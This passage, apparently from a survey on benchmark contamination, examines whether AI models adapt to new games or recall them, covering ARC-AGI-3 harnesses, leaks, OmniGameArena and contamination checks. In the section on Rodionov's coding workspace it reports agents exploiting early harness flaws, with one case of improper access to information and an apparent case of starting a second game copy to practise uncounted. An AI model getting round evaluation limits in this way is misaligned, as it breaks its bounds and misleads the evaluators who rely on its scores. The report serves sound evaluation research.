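(The formula printed in the technical report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115% as the maximum.)

On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 100%, one that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 4%. The harness ends the attempt after 100 actions, five times the baseline, so the cutoff can lower a model's score on the level by at most 4 percentage points. A model that needs only 15 actions would score 178%, but level scores are capped at 115%.

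Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, which is the example that ARC Prize uses, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25}{15} \approx 47\%$$

A model that finishes only the tutorial, at human speed, scores 1/15, or about 7%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very fast play on early levels doesn't make up for not completing later ones.

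At first, the baseline was the second-best of the ten human players, and a level score could not exceed 100%. In April, soon after the launch, ARC Prize moved the baseline to the median player and raised the limit. It had found a level where a lucky early choice decided the minimum number of actions, and a player who scored below 100% overall despite beating the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one. The change added about half a percentage point to scores, which was a lot for models near zero. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the launch scores, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 behind it at 0.25%. The technical report, dated after the change, has Opus first at 0.50% and Gemini second at 0.40%.

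The median also covers only people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the performance of a typical person who tried it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The table shows selected scores on the semi-private games in 2026. The Provider Adapter is a second harness that ARC Prize introduced in September.

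| Reported | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

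Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% scandalously bad compared with human play but scandalously good compared with other models. Two weeks later, Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The test conditions also changed in June, when ARC Prize began using a new prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. The new wording may therefore explain some of the rise after May, but it can hardly account for an increase from under 2% to over 60%.

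GPT-6 Astra also played efficiently. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out the mechanics. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

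The human baseline includes the actions people used to find out how the game works. A model that uses half as many either explored very efficiently or started with a good idea of what to expect, so the action count alone can't distinguish adaptation from recall.

### The dispute over harnesses

At launch, ARC Prize tested every model with the same short prompt and without tools or special software (a "harness"). It argued that a truly general system should not need help designed for a particular task, and that a score achieved with a clever harness measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness.

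ARC Prize's main evidence came from harnesses built by hired researchers around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. One harness, from Duke University, let a model run Python code to search the record of its past actions. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In bp35, the model scored 0% both with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that models can read the grids well enough to play, and that a harness that works on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

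The result for tr87 supports the first conclusion. It supports the second less strongly, because tr87 is not among the three games that ARC Prize lists as targets. If that list is right, the harness carried over to tr87, which its builders had not worked on, but failed on bp35. The failure may have more to do with difficulty, since half of the human players finished tr87 but only one in seven finished bp35.

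OpenAI objected to the official harness in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A 64×64 grid takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see about 42 frames at most, while the longest public level takes a person 578 actions.

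OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material before the context window fills up. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. The 38.3% is not directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which comes from the semi-private games, though some coverage compared the two. OpenAI also had an interest in a higher score.

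Chollet largely accepted the objection. In a reply included in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but approved general settings available to every customer. Since September, ARC Prize has reported two scores. One uses the standard harness, which lets a model keep whatever notes it writes. The other uses the Provider Adapter, which adds the developer's own way of preserving reasoning and condensing long histories.

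With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across six effort settings, so reasoning effort made almost no difference. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences aren't meaningful, but the gap between the harnesses is too large to be chance.

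OpenAI's two settings contain no information about the games, so a model can't recall an answer from them. The adapter score is the better measure of whether a model can work out a new game, because the standard score also depends on how well the model decides what to write down before it loses its thoughts after each move. That is a useful skill, but the human players could remember their thoughts between moves.

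The standard harness makes it easier to look for signs that a model remembers a game from training, because the model's notes can be inspected, whereas the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden from ARC Prize. Astra used its notes to record rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening a coloured mechanism. Notes like these show a model building an account of a particular game. If the model instead recognized the game from training, the evidence might appear only in its hidden reasoning.

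### New games taken for old ones

The best evidence of how earlier models went wrong comes from 160 recorded runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize staff wrote down the right strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the agents' findings by hand. Both models scored under 0.5% on the semi-private set at the time.

The models often mistook a new game for a known one. Their reasoning mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong, Breakout, Boulder Dash and others. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, and looked for sand physics in cd82, the game with the paint container. In such cases, the model inferred how the whole game worked from a visual resemblance, then used its actions to test moves from the other game.

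Contamination usually raises scores, but here knowledge of old games apparently lowered them, as old habits did for Qwen3-32B in the dilemma with changed payoffs. The mistakes suggest that the rules of these games were new to the models, since nothing they had learned about the old games applied.

However, GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in normal runs, so ARC Prize used a special mode that asked for fuller descriptions. A model asked to describe an unfamiliar scene may make comparisons that it would not otherwise act on. ARC Prize also does not report how many runs went wrong because of such comparisons.

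More often, the models noticed what an action did but did not work out what it was for. By its sixth step in cd82, Opus had seen that one button turned the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions into a plan for copying the picture.

In other runs, a model won a level without working out its rules. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, and Opus kept using the same theory and got stuck. An evaluator who saw only the first result would have counted it as successful adaptation. This is a good reason to weight later levels more heavily and to include levels in which a plausible wrong theory fails.

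### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Models with code tools came close to a perfect public score well before GPT-6 Astra. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) gave models a workspace where they could write and run Python, and compared four sets of instructions. The simplest set required the model to keep a written description of the game. The most demanding set also required it to write a program that reproduced every recorded frame exactly, check the program against the record, and simplify it regularly.

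GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level under the most demanding instructions, scoring about 99% with less than half as many actions as the human baseline. At the highest reasoning effort, it also finished every level with only a written description, using 41% fewer actions than people. The same model on the same 25 games scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and about 99% with a coding workspace.

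Rodionov claims only that the public set has become too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games, so its training data could include them, along with the human recordings and discussions of solutions. Rodionov did not test it on unpublished games. The agent could not see the benchmark's name or the game's code and had no web search, but it might still have recognized a game from how it looked.

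GPT-5.4 was already available when ARC Prize released the full public set, so it can't have trained on those games, apart from a few from the 2025 preview. It scored between 31% and 54% in Rodionov's workspace, depending on the instructions and the effort setting. GPT-5.5, which came out later, scored between 51% and 75%. A large part of the success with code tools therefore doesn't depend on having trained on the games. It is unknown how much of GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 came from better reasoning and how much from published solutions.

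An agent with a computer can also find answers during the test. Early versions of Rodionov's harness exposed enough information for an agent to recover a game's true code, search the web or start a second copy of the game to practise on. Keeping a game secret is of little use to an evaluator if the agent can practise it without using up counted actions. Rodionov found one clear case of improper access to information and one apparent case of an agent starting a second copy. The later harness runs in a sealed container and blocks these routes.

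### Leaks through a developer's servers

The 55 games are only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send them to a developer's servers to test a model that runs there. Every frame of every attempt passes through the developer's systems, and a log of a few good attempts would amount to a set of solutions.

ARC Prize's testing policy requires every provider to agree not to retain any of this data. If a provider keeps customers' prompts and will not make an exception, its models can't take the test. ARC Prize also leaves web search off, because a search query could put part of a game on the internet. These are sensible precautions, but outsiders have to trust that the provider follows the agreement.

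ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. If models do better on the public games to begin with, a narrowing gap could be a sign that the semi-private games have leaked. For ARC-AGI-3, however, ARC Prize now expects models to do better on the semi-private games, so a leak would widen the gap. Once a model scores close to 100%, the gap is too small to indicate much.

The competition, which runs on Kaggle, largely avoids this problem. The winning entries can run offline, so they don't have to send the games to a model developer, and ARC Prize gives the fully private set to only a few partners. According to Faisal, a team called Tufa Labs won in 2026 with a score of 72.56%. The team had also won a mid-year prize with an openly available model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which played by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, hand-made tools had made the model play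 worse. Another prizewinner found that results on the public games poorly predicted the score on the hidden ones.

The winning entry didn't need a model developer's servers, so a leak through them is unlikely to explain its score of 72.56%. But competitors build their entries for ARC-AGI-3, so domain-specific preparation may account for much of the score. Nobody wrote a harness with ARC-AGI-3 strategies for the leading commercial models, but ARC Prize had to send their developers the test games, which makes a leak harder to rule out.

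### Training on the genre

Developers may also have trained commercial models for this kind of game. In April, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That holds only if developers did not train their models for such games. Claude Opus 5 was developed after the format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility that Anthropic trained it on similar puzzles. ARC Prize, however, attributed the model's lead to better logical reasoning.

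Some outside evidence comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with two other models, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

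A player can't learn hidden rules from feedback before it has acted, so Opus 5 must have inferred them, through transfer or recall, from the look of the puzzle and what it knew about such puzzles. Ning considers the results consistent with training on data from the genre, though they don't show what data Anthropic used. The results cover only one model and a few games, and the two benchmarks may reward different skills.

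GPT-6 Astra has the most striking result, but no comparable test of it on a private set by other designers has settled the matter. ARC Prize regards its score as meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that it amounts to general intelligence, noting that the games have fixed rules, closed goals and a narrow format.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Replacing the benchmark about once a year is also one of ARC Prize's defences against leaks. But a low score on ARC-AGI-4 would not show that familiarity with the genre inflated the 2026 results, because the new benchmark may demand a different ability. Testing for that inflation would require giving the same models new games in the ARC-AGI-3 format, with mechanics that none of the 135 existing games use.

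## OmniGameArena and other checks for whether a model already knows a game

ARC Prize noticed from Gemini 3's written reasoning that the model knew the colour code of ARC's older puzzles. Evaluators can also look for such knowledge deliberately. For *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built twelve new video games, searched the web for them before release and asked a model to recognize them from screenshots. Other evaluators quiz models, compare dates, plant markers in published files, search training data, or look for traces of training in a model's predictions. These checks can show that a model knows a game but can't rule it out.

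### Recognizing a game from a screenshot

Lin and colleagues made their games in Unreal Engine 5, a widely used toolkit for building 3D games. Seven are for one player, three are contests between two players, and two require cooperation. In LastStand, floor tiles fall away and the player must avoid falling. In SharedFloor, two players prepare and deliver orders in the same workspace. The model receives images of the game and outputs keyboard and mouse actions.

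Before release, the researchers searched the web for the exact names, task phrases, rule descriptions and scoring events, to keep anything already online out of the benchmark. Such a search can only find matching words, so searching for gg-bench's "Light Out Duel" would not have turned up Kayles, the same game under an older name. Some of the graphics also came from a public marketplace, so a model may have seen the same objects in other games.

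For the recognition test, Lin and colleagues showed screenshots to a single model (they give Gemini as the example) and asked it to name each game and describe its mechanics. They did the same with three older test suites:

| Suite | Games | Named (%) | Mechanics described (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 66.7 | 100 |
| lmgame-Bench | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| Orak | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0 | 50 |

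The model couldn't name any of the new games, but it described the mechanics of six. This more likely reflects knowledge of the genre than memorized rules, although Lin and colleagues treat correct descriptions as a sign of memorization. ObstacleRun2D, for example, is a side-scrolling game in which the player runs and jumps to the end of a level. Anyone who has played a platform game could guess that from one picture. The model also seems to have guessed on BALROG, where it described the mechanics of at least two games that it couldn't name.

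Evidence of a leak would be stronger if the model stated something that the screenshot doesn't show, such as the order of the tasks in SceneEscape, a puzzle game in which characters give the player tasks. Gemini 3's remark that 3 means green was evidence of this kind. Evaluators could also show the screenshots to people who have never seen the games. If those people described half of the mechanics too, the model's descriptions would be no reason to suspect a leak.

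The zero in the table is also less conclusive than it looks, because twelve games are a small sample. Suppose the model would recognize a share $p$ of all games made in this way. The chance that it recognizes none of twelve is $(1-p)^{12}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

At 95% confidence, the true recognition rate could be as high as about 22%. The difference from the older suites is still far too large to be due to chance.

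A model can also know how to play a game without knowing its name. SharedFloor sounds a lot like Overcooked, a published series about filling kitchen orders as a team. A model that answered "Overcooked" would be wrong, but most of what it had read about Overcooked would probably apply to SharedFloor. Evaluators who recorded models' wrong answers would therefore know which published games to compare with the new ones.

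The result may not hold for later models, because the paper describes all twelve games and gives their scoring formulas, along with successful strategies for two of them.

### Practice that doesn't carry over

None of the twelve systems did best in every game on their first attempts. GPT-5.5 led in four of the seven one-player games. NitroGen, a game-playing model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, never scored above 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues conclude that the new games are well outside its training. But NitroGen acts on one image at a time, without the history of recent images that the language models had, so novelty isn't the only reason for its low scores.

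The researchers then measured how four models improved with practice on LastStand and SharedFloor. In each round, a model played five times, read the records, listed what had gone wrong and wrote a strategy note of up to 1,200 tokens for the next round. Another model rejected notes that relied on memorizing the map. The models completed ten such rounds after the first attempt. Their weights never changed, so any real improvement came from the notes.

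All four models improved on both games. In LastStand, Claude Opus 4.6 went from surviving 15% of the maximum time to 79% in its best round. But the two Claude models dropped between 40 and 52 percentage points from their best round to their last, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost all of their gains.

Lin and colleagues took each model's best note and tried it on three variants of LastStand. The first has the same rules but a different random seed. In the second, connected groups of tiles fall together instead of single tiles, and in the third the falling tiles follow the player. The table shows how much the note changed the share of the maximum time survived, in percentage points:

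| Model | Original | New seed | Groups of tiles | Tiles follow player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +64 | +28 | −17 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +62 | −10 | −27 | −4 |
| GPT-5.5 | +54 | +29 | +42 | +1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +70 | +27 | −6 | +2 |

The notes from the Claude models and Gemini recommended staying put, such as standing still unless the player's own tile turned red. This works when tiles fall one at a time, but not when a whole group disappears. GPT-5.5's note was to move briefly and then reassess, which worked in both cases. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gain on the original game and the only note that helped on every variant. Four models and one game are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results show that a large gain on a game need not carry over to its variants.

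The column for the new seed is the most surprising. Only the position is new, yet the gains fell by almost half or more, and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse with its note than without it. The notes may have been too specific to the original sequence of falling tiles, although the judge was supposed to prevent this.

Luck is another reason for the drop. Each round's score averages only five games, and the researchers picked the best of ten rounds. If the spread they report for GPT-5.5's first attempts is a standard deviation and stays the same, the best of ten rounds would beat the true average by about 18 points, a third of the model's gain on the original game, even if all ten notes were equally good. The results on the variants don't have this problem because they come from fresh games.

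SharedFloor's variants changed only the positions of the workbenches and items, and the notes helped in all 12 combinations of model and variant, by 6% to 56%. These notes were coordination instructions for each player to check what the other was holding before choosing an order and to keep away from the other's workstation.

These experiments also provide a small, controlled case of contamination. A strategy note works much like a page of advice in the training data, but the researchers know exactly what it contains. They could compare play with and without the note, which nobody can do for a page that a commercial model may have read. In LastStand, the advice helped on the original game but often hurt once the best strategy had changed.

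### Asking the model

The simplest check is to quiz the model about the game, which requires only ordinary chat access. It is most useful for published games, where contamination is likely. *FlashAdventure* (2025) uses 34 old browser games, such as detective stories and room escapes, chosen from those with human walkthroughs. These walkthroughs give the full solution step by step, so a model that remembered one could follow it without solving anything. Thirteen human players finished 97.1% of their games, in 26 minutes on average, while the agents struggled to complete whole stories.

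GPT-4o reportedly answered only 3 of 10 quiz questions about facts from the games correctly. This is weak evidence that it knew little about them, because with ten questions, that score is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The interpretation also depends on the questions. If each had four answers to choose from, guessing would get 2.5 right on average. If they asked for something arbitrary, such as the code of a safe, even one correct answer would be strong evidence that the model had read about the game.

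A quiz therefore needs questions whose answers nobody could guess from the genre. It also needs questions about a game that the model certainly knows, to show that it answers when it can. Aguilar Martín included such a control in the test where GPT-5.4 answered that it knew nothing about the pieces of the 5×5 chess game. Questions about nonexistent games would show how often a model makes up an answer.

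A model that correctly answers questions it couldn't have guessed knows something about the game, but it may not use that knowledge when playing. Wrong answers are less conclusive, because a model may fail to recall a walkthrough when asked about it out of context but continue it correctly when shown the room it describes. Evaluators could test for this by showing the model a scene from the middle of a game and asking what comes next, choosing a scene that doesn't reveal the answer.

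### Dates and marker strings

Comparing a game's release date with a model's training cutoff is just as easy. A later release date rules out training on the game itself, but a developer's stated cutoff may apply only to the main stage of training on web text. Later stages often use collections of problems and solutions, which can contain newer material. The exact copies of logic puzzles that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data were in one of these collections. An evaluator should therefore ask for the date of the newest data used at any stage.

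If a game is older than the model's training cutoff, its date shows only that the model could have trained on it. Comparing scores on games from before and after the cutoff can help, but only if the two groups are equally hard. A game generator makes it easier to match difficulty, because the evaluator can choose at random which of its games to publish and which to keep private.

To use a marker string, the evaluator must put the same long random string in every test file before publication and ask developers to exclude files containing it from training data. Later, the evaluator gives a model the beginning of the string and asks for the rest. A model that had never seen the string would guess eight random hexadecimal digits correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so a correct completion almost certainly means the string was in the training data.

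Completing the string is weaker evidence about the game itself, because people may quote the string in discussions of contamination without including any of the test. Failure to complete it is weaker evidence still, because the model may have seen the string too rarely to memorize it, or been trained on a page about the game that didn't include it. For example, someone who explains a game's winning strategy on a forum is unlikely to paste in the string, so a developer who filters out every file containing it would still collect the forum post.

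### Searching the training data

If a developer publishes a model's training data, evaluators can search it directly for the game. A text search finds shared strings of words, while a search by meaning can also find rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues used both to search Olmo 3's training data for four benchmarks: two sets of programming problems (CodeForces, from competitions, and MBPP, with simpler tasks), the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and the reasoning problems of MuSR. None of these is a game, but the same method would work on rulebooks and strategy guides.

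The researchers searched a 1% random sample of the data from the main stages of training and all of the later training sets, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared each test item with every passage. For the programming problems, a language model then judged whether the closest matches were true duplicates, and a stronger model checked the pairs the first model flagged.

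All of the MBPP problems and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate in meaning among their 100 closest matches in each training set. The researchers call these figures lower bounds because the first judge missed some duplicates that people had identified. But that judge also flagged up to 5.5% of pairs that people had judged not to be duplicates. At that rate, 100 unrelated passages would almost always produce at least one false alarm. The check by the stronger model should have removed many of these, but the 76% could still be too high. The single closest match was a duplicate for 28% of the CodeForces problems, and false alarms should affect this figure much less because it relies on one comparison per problem instead of 100.

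Spiesberger and colleagues tried the filters that developers describe for models such as GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, and found that they caught very few of the duplicates. The best filter removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces. All of them together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. A developer can therefore truthfully report filtering out a test while leaving almost all of the rewordings in place.

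The search found no duplicates of MuSR, but it covered only a 1% sample, so it had a 99% chance of missing a document that occurs once in the full data. If there were 100 such documents, the sample would miss all of them 37% of the time. There would have to be about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the rules of an obscure board game may well appear on fewer pages. Even a search of all the data would probably miss a disguised game such as the race to 15.

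### How much near-copies help

Finding a near-copy in the data doesn't show that it raised the model's score. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by training Olmo 3 further on exact or reworded copies of half of a benchmark, then testing it on both halves. These are some of the results, as the percentage of correct answers:

| Training | MuSR, copied half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, copied half | MBPP, other half |
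|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Reworded copies | 85.8 | 86.2 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

(The table gives one of three kinds of rewording for MuSR, and the other two did about as well. The first row has a single score for each benchmark.)

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points both on problems it had trained on and on problems it had not. Training on reworded problems raised scores as much as training on exact copies. Training on passages that resembled the test items only in topic barely changed MuSR scores.

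The researchers also tested whether the improvement carried over to other benchmarks. After the training on MuSR, scores on True Detective, a set of mystery puzzles, stayed about the same. They call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on one benchmark but not on related ones. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective before and after the training, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. Training on rewordings of MBPP did raise scores on another programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks like a real improvement in skill. Training on rewordings of ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help, and in one case it lowered scores by more than 8 points.

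To make the experiment more realistic, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They then mixed four rewordings of each of 125 MuSR problems into a set of 10,000 ordinary examples and trained Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on it. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 problems than the same models trained without the rewordings. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the uncontaminated version getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes. Although each problem had only four rewordings, the 500 rewordings together made up 5% of the training set.

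If games behave like MuSR, training on disguised copies of some of a generator's games would raise scores on the generator's other games, including unpublished ones. A search for a secret game would then find nothing, even though contamination had raised the score. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. GENSTRAT's six games from outside its generator could serve as that second benchmark.

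### Statistical traces of training

Most developers don't publish their training data, but evaluators can use a membership test to try to infer from a model's predictions whether it was trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures the probability the model assigns to each token of the text, on the assumption that these probabilities are higher for text it was trained on. The evaluator needs access to the probabilities, which developers often don't provide.

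In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined ten such tests. They trained models on a random half of each of six sets of mathematics and science questions, then checked whether the tests could identify that half. They scored each test by how often it ranked a random question from the trained half above a random question from the other half, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

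The tests worked moderately well right after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had trained on worked solutions. The simple probability test scored 75%. A more demanding test scored 89%, but it requires a reference model for comparison and assumes knowledge of the kind of data the model trained on. Wang and colleagues then briefly trained the model on other questions with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers it generated itself. The scores fell to 61% and 80%. After 156 steps, far fewer than developers typically use for reasoning models, the simple probability test performed close to chance.

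The reinforcement learning hid the evidence of contamination but left most of the gain in exam scores. After the same training, the contaminated model averaged 45.6% and an uncontaminated one 40.5%.

Wang and colleagues trace this effect to clipping, which limits how far a single reinforcement learning update can change the model. When they removed clipping, the simple test's score fell by only 2 points instead of 14. More training on worked solutions to other questions didn't hide the contamination either. Many developers use reinforcement learning with clipping, so they may conceal contamination unintentionally.

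Membership tests did even worse when contamination came after all other training. Wang and colleagues took four finished reasoning models and trained them on half of the exam questions, with step-by-step solutions. The models' average exam scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but most membership tests stayed near 50%. One reason is that the models also became more confident on the half they had not seen, which removed the difference that the tests rely on. This agrees with the MuSR results, where training on half of a benchmark raised scores on both halves.

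The same problem would arise with games. An evaluator might compare the probabilities that a model gives to published rulebooks with those it gives to fresh rulebooks from the same generator. If the model has trained heavily on that generator's games, the probabilities may be equally high for both, and the test would not detect the training.

Even a score of 75% is not much use for judging one game. If the test's scores follow bell curves of equal width and the evaluator accepts 5% false alarms, the test would catch about 25% of the trained texts. A test with a score of 61% would catch about 11%. A negative result for a single rulebook is therefore almost uninformative, although the average over many rulebooks could reveal a difference. These experiments used models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are small, and the tests could work differently on larger ones.

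### More private questions in a public ranking

Since these checks miss so much, some evaluators rely more on secrecy. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages nine evaluations, none of them a game. On September 4, 2026, it raised the weight of private test sets from 20% to 40% to make the ranking harder for developers to manipulate (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Later that month it added a private set of office tasks. The company says this brought the share of evaluations with private questions or answers to 45%.

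In version 5, from October, the private part makes up 60% of the total weight. According to the weights Artificial Analysis lists, this part consists of office projects (15%), changes to open-source code (15%), factual knowledge (15%), physics problems (10%) and office automation (5%). The company describes only the solutions to the physics problems as held out. Hidden answers prevent a model from memorizing an answer key, but a developer who knows the questions can still have another model solve them and train on the results.

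The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version of the index and 12 points behind in version 5, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report attributes the change to the removal of scores that developers had gained by optimizing for public questions. That may be part of the reason, but version 5 also added harder tasks and changed the weights, and either could have widened the gap. Comparing public and private questions written in the same way would separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of difficulty.

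Private questions can also resemble public ones. Artificial Analysis has published a small set of examples for its private office projects, which helps developers understand the test but gives them something to imitate.

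## What separates adaptation from recall across the cases

No check can prove that a game is new to a model, so evaluators also need evidence from the play itself. What they can learn from the play depends on the test's setup, because a player given the full rules can adapt before the first move, while a player given none has to learn from feedback.

| Test | Novelty secured | What the player receives | Opponent | Yardstick | How the games could leak |
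|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with knights and bishops swapped | Position | The rules, with the swap | None | Same task on the ordinary board | Chess960 games are public |
| Dilemmas with changed payoffs | Rule, often strategy | The payoffs | Another player or fixed offers | Best reply | Textbooks cover the originals |
| GAVEL | Rule | The rules as code | Search program | Quality of the game, not of a player | Shared parent games |
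| GVGAI-LLM | Little | Rules in English | The game's own characters | Win rate, beside search programs | Already online |
| XLand (AdA) | Position and rule, within one family | Goal, with some rules hidden | None in the main test | Copy trained further on the test tasks | Close relatives among the practice tasks |
| gg-bench | Surface, and rule in part of the set | Rulebook and legal moves | Self-play agent | Win rate | Old games under new names |
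| Code world models | Rule | Rulebook and five game records | Gemini choosing moves directly | Program accuracy and match results | Published rulebooks |
| GENSTRAT | Rule | Rulebook and legal moves | Other models, equilibrium players | Chips and regret | Training on the generator |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Surface and rule | Controls but no rules | None | Number of actions people needed | Developers' servers, lookalike games |
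| OmniGameArena | Surface and position | Images of the game | None in seven of twelve games | Score, and gain from practice | Published descriptions |

Strategy novelty is the hardest kind to ensure. When a test changes a game's payoffs, an evaluator can check whether the best replies in the old and new games differ. In larger games, this comparison requires a strong player for each version, and test designers mostly relied on new rules to require new strategy.

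### Generated rules or hand-made games

With a generator, an evaluator can produce hundreds of games and control how they differ, for example by changing a single rule or by drawing a new hidden rule for the same game. But games from one generator resemble each other. All of GENSTRAT's betting games use the same kinds of phases, so a developer who trains a model on some of them also prepares it for the rest.

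Hand-made games can be more different from one another and from anything published, but they are slow to make. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, thinking of a new game was often harder than programming it. The designers tested 414 candidates on 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts, and the final set has 135 games. In GENSTRAT, 2,000 games passed the filters without anyone playing them. Designers of hand-made games also have to rely on their own judgement of how different a game is from published ones, since nobody can compare it with every game ever made.

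A sensible compromise is to use generated games for the controlled comparisons and a smaller hand-made set to check whether the results hold for other games. GENSTRAT's six extra games come close to this, although Shadarevian and colleagues built them with the same engine as the betting games. Games from other designers would be a stricter check.

### Scores that rise with practice

If a player does better on the fifth attempt than on the first, it has probably learned something, but that may be only the controls or the map, not the rules. An evaluator can separate these by running two series of attempts. In the first, the hidden rule stays the same. In the second, the program picks the rule at random before each attempt, so remembering the last one doesn't help. Practice with the controls should raise scores in both series, while learning the rule should raise them only in the first.

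A flat score is also ambiguous, because a model that fails to improve may have worked out the rule and then lost its earlier reasoning. When OpenAI published its test of ARC-AGI-3's harness in July 2026, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level of cd82, the game with the paint container. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning.

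### Beliefs that change after a failure

Scores don't show what a player believes. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Participants who finished a practice game within ten minutes received three games each, and an on-screen reminder appeared if they stopped talking for about ten seconds. The October 2026 dataset contains 144 completed games by 64 people, with their speech matched to 136,876 actions, and 250 runs by language models on the same games.

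The researchers listed 354 mechanisms in the games, such as a green support that disappears when clicked, and looked for the moment when each player understood each one. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the labelling. The researchers checked 100 labels for the moment of understanding and found 97 correct.

One participant believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change. The participant later found that clicking the shape's white end was enough and took back the earlier explanation. People accepted 15 false beliefs of this kind and corrected 11 (73%). Models with specialised harnesses accepted 593 in 119 completed runs and corrected 451 (76%).

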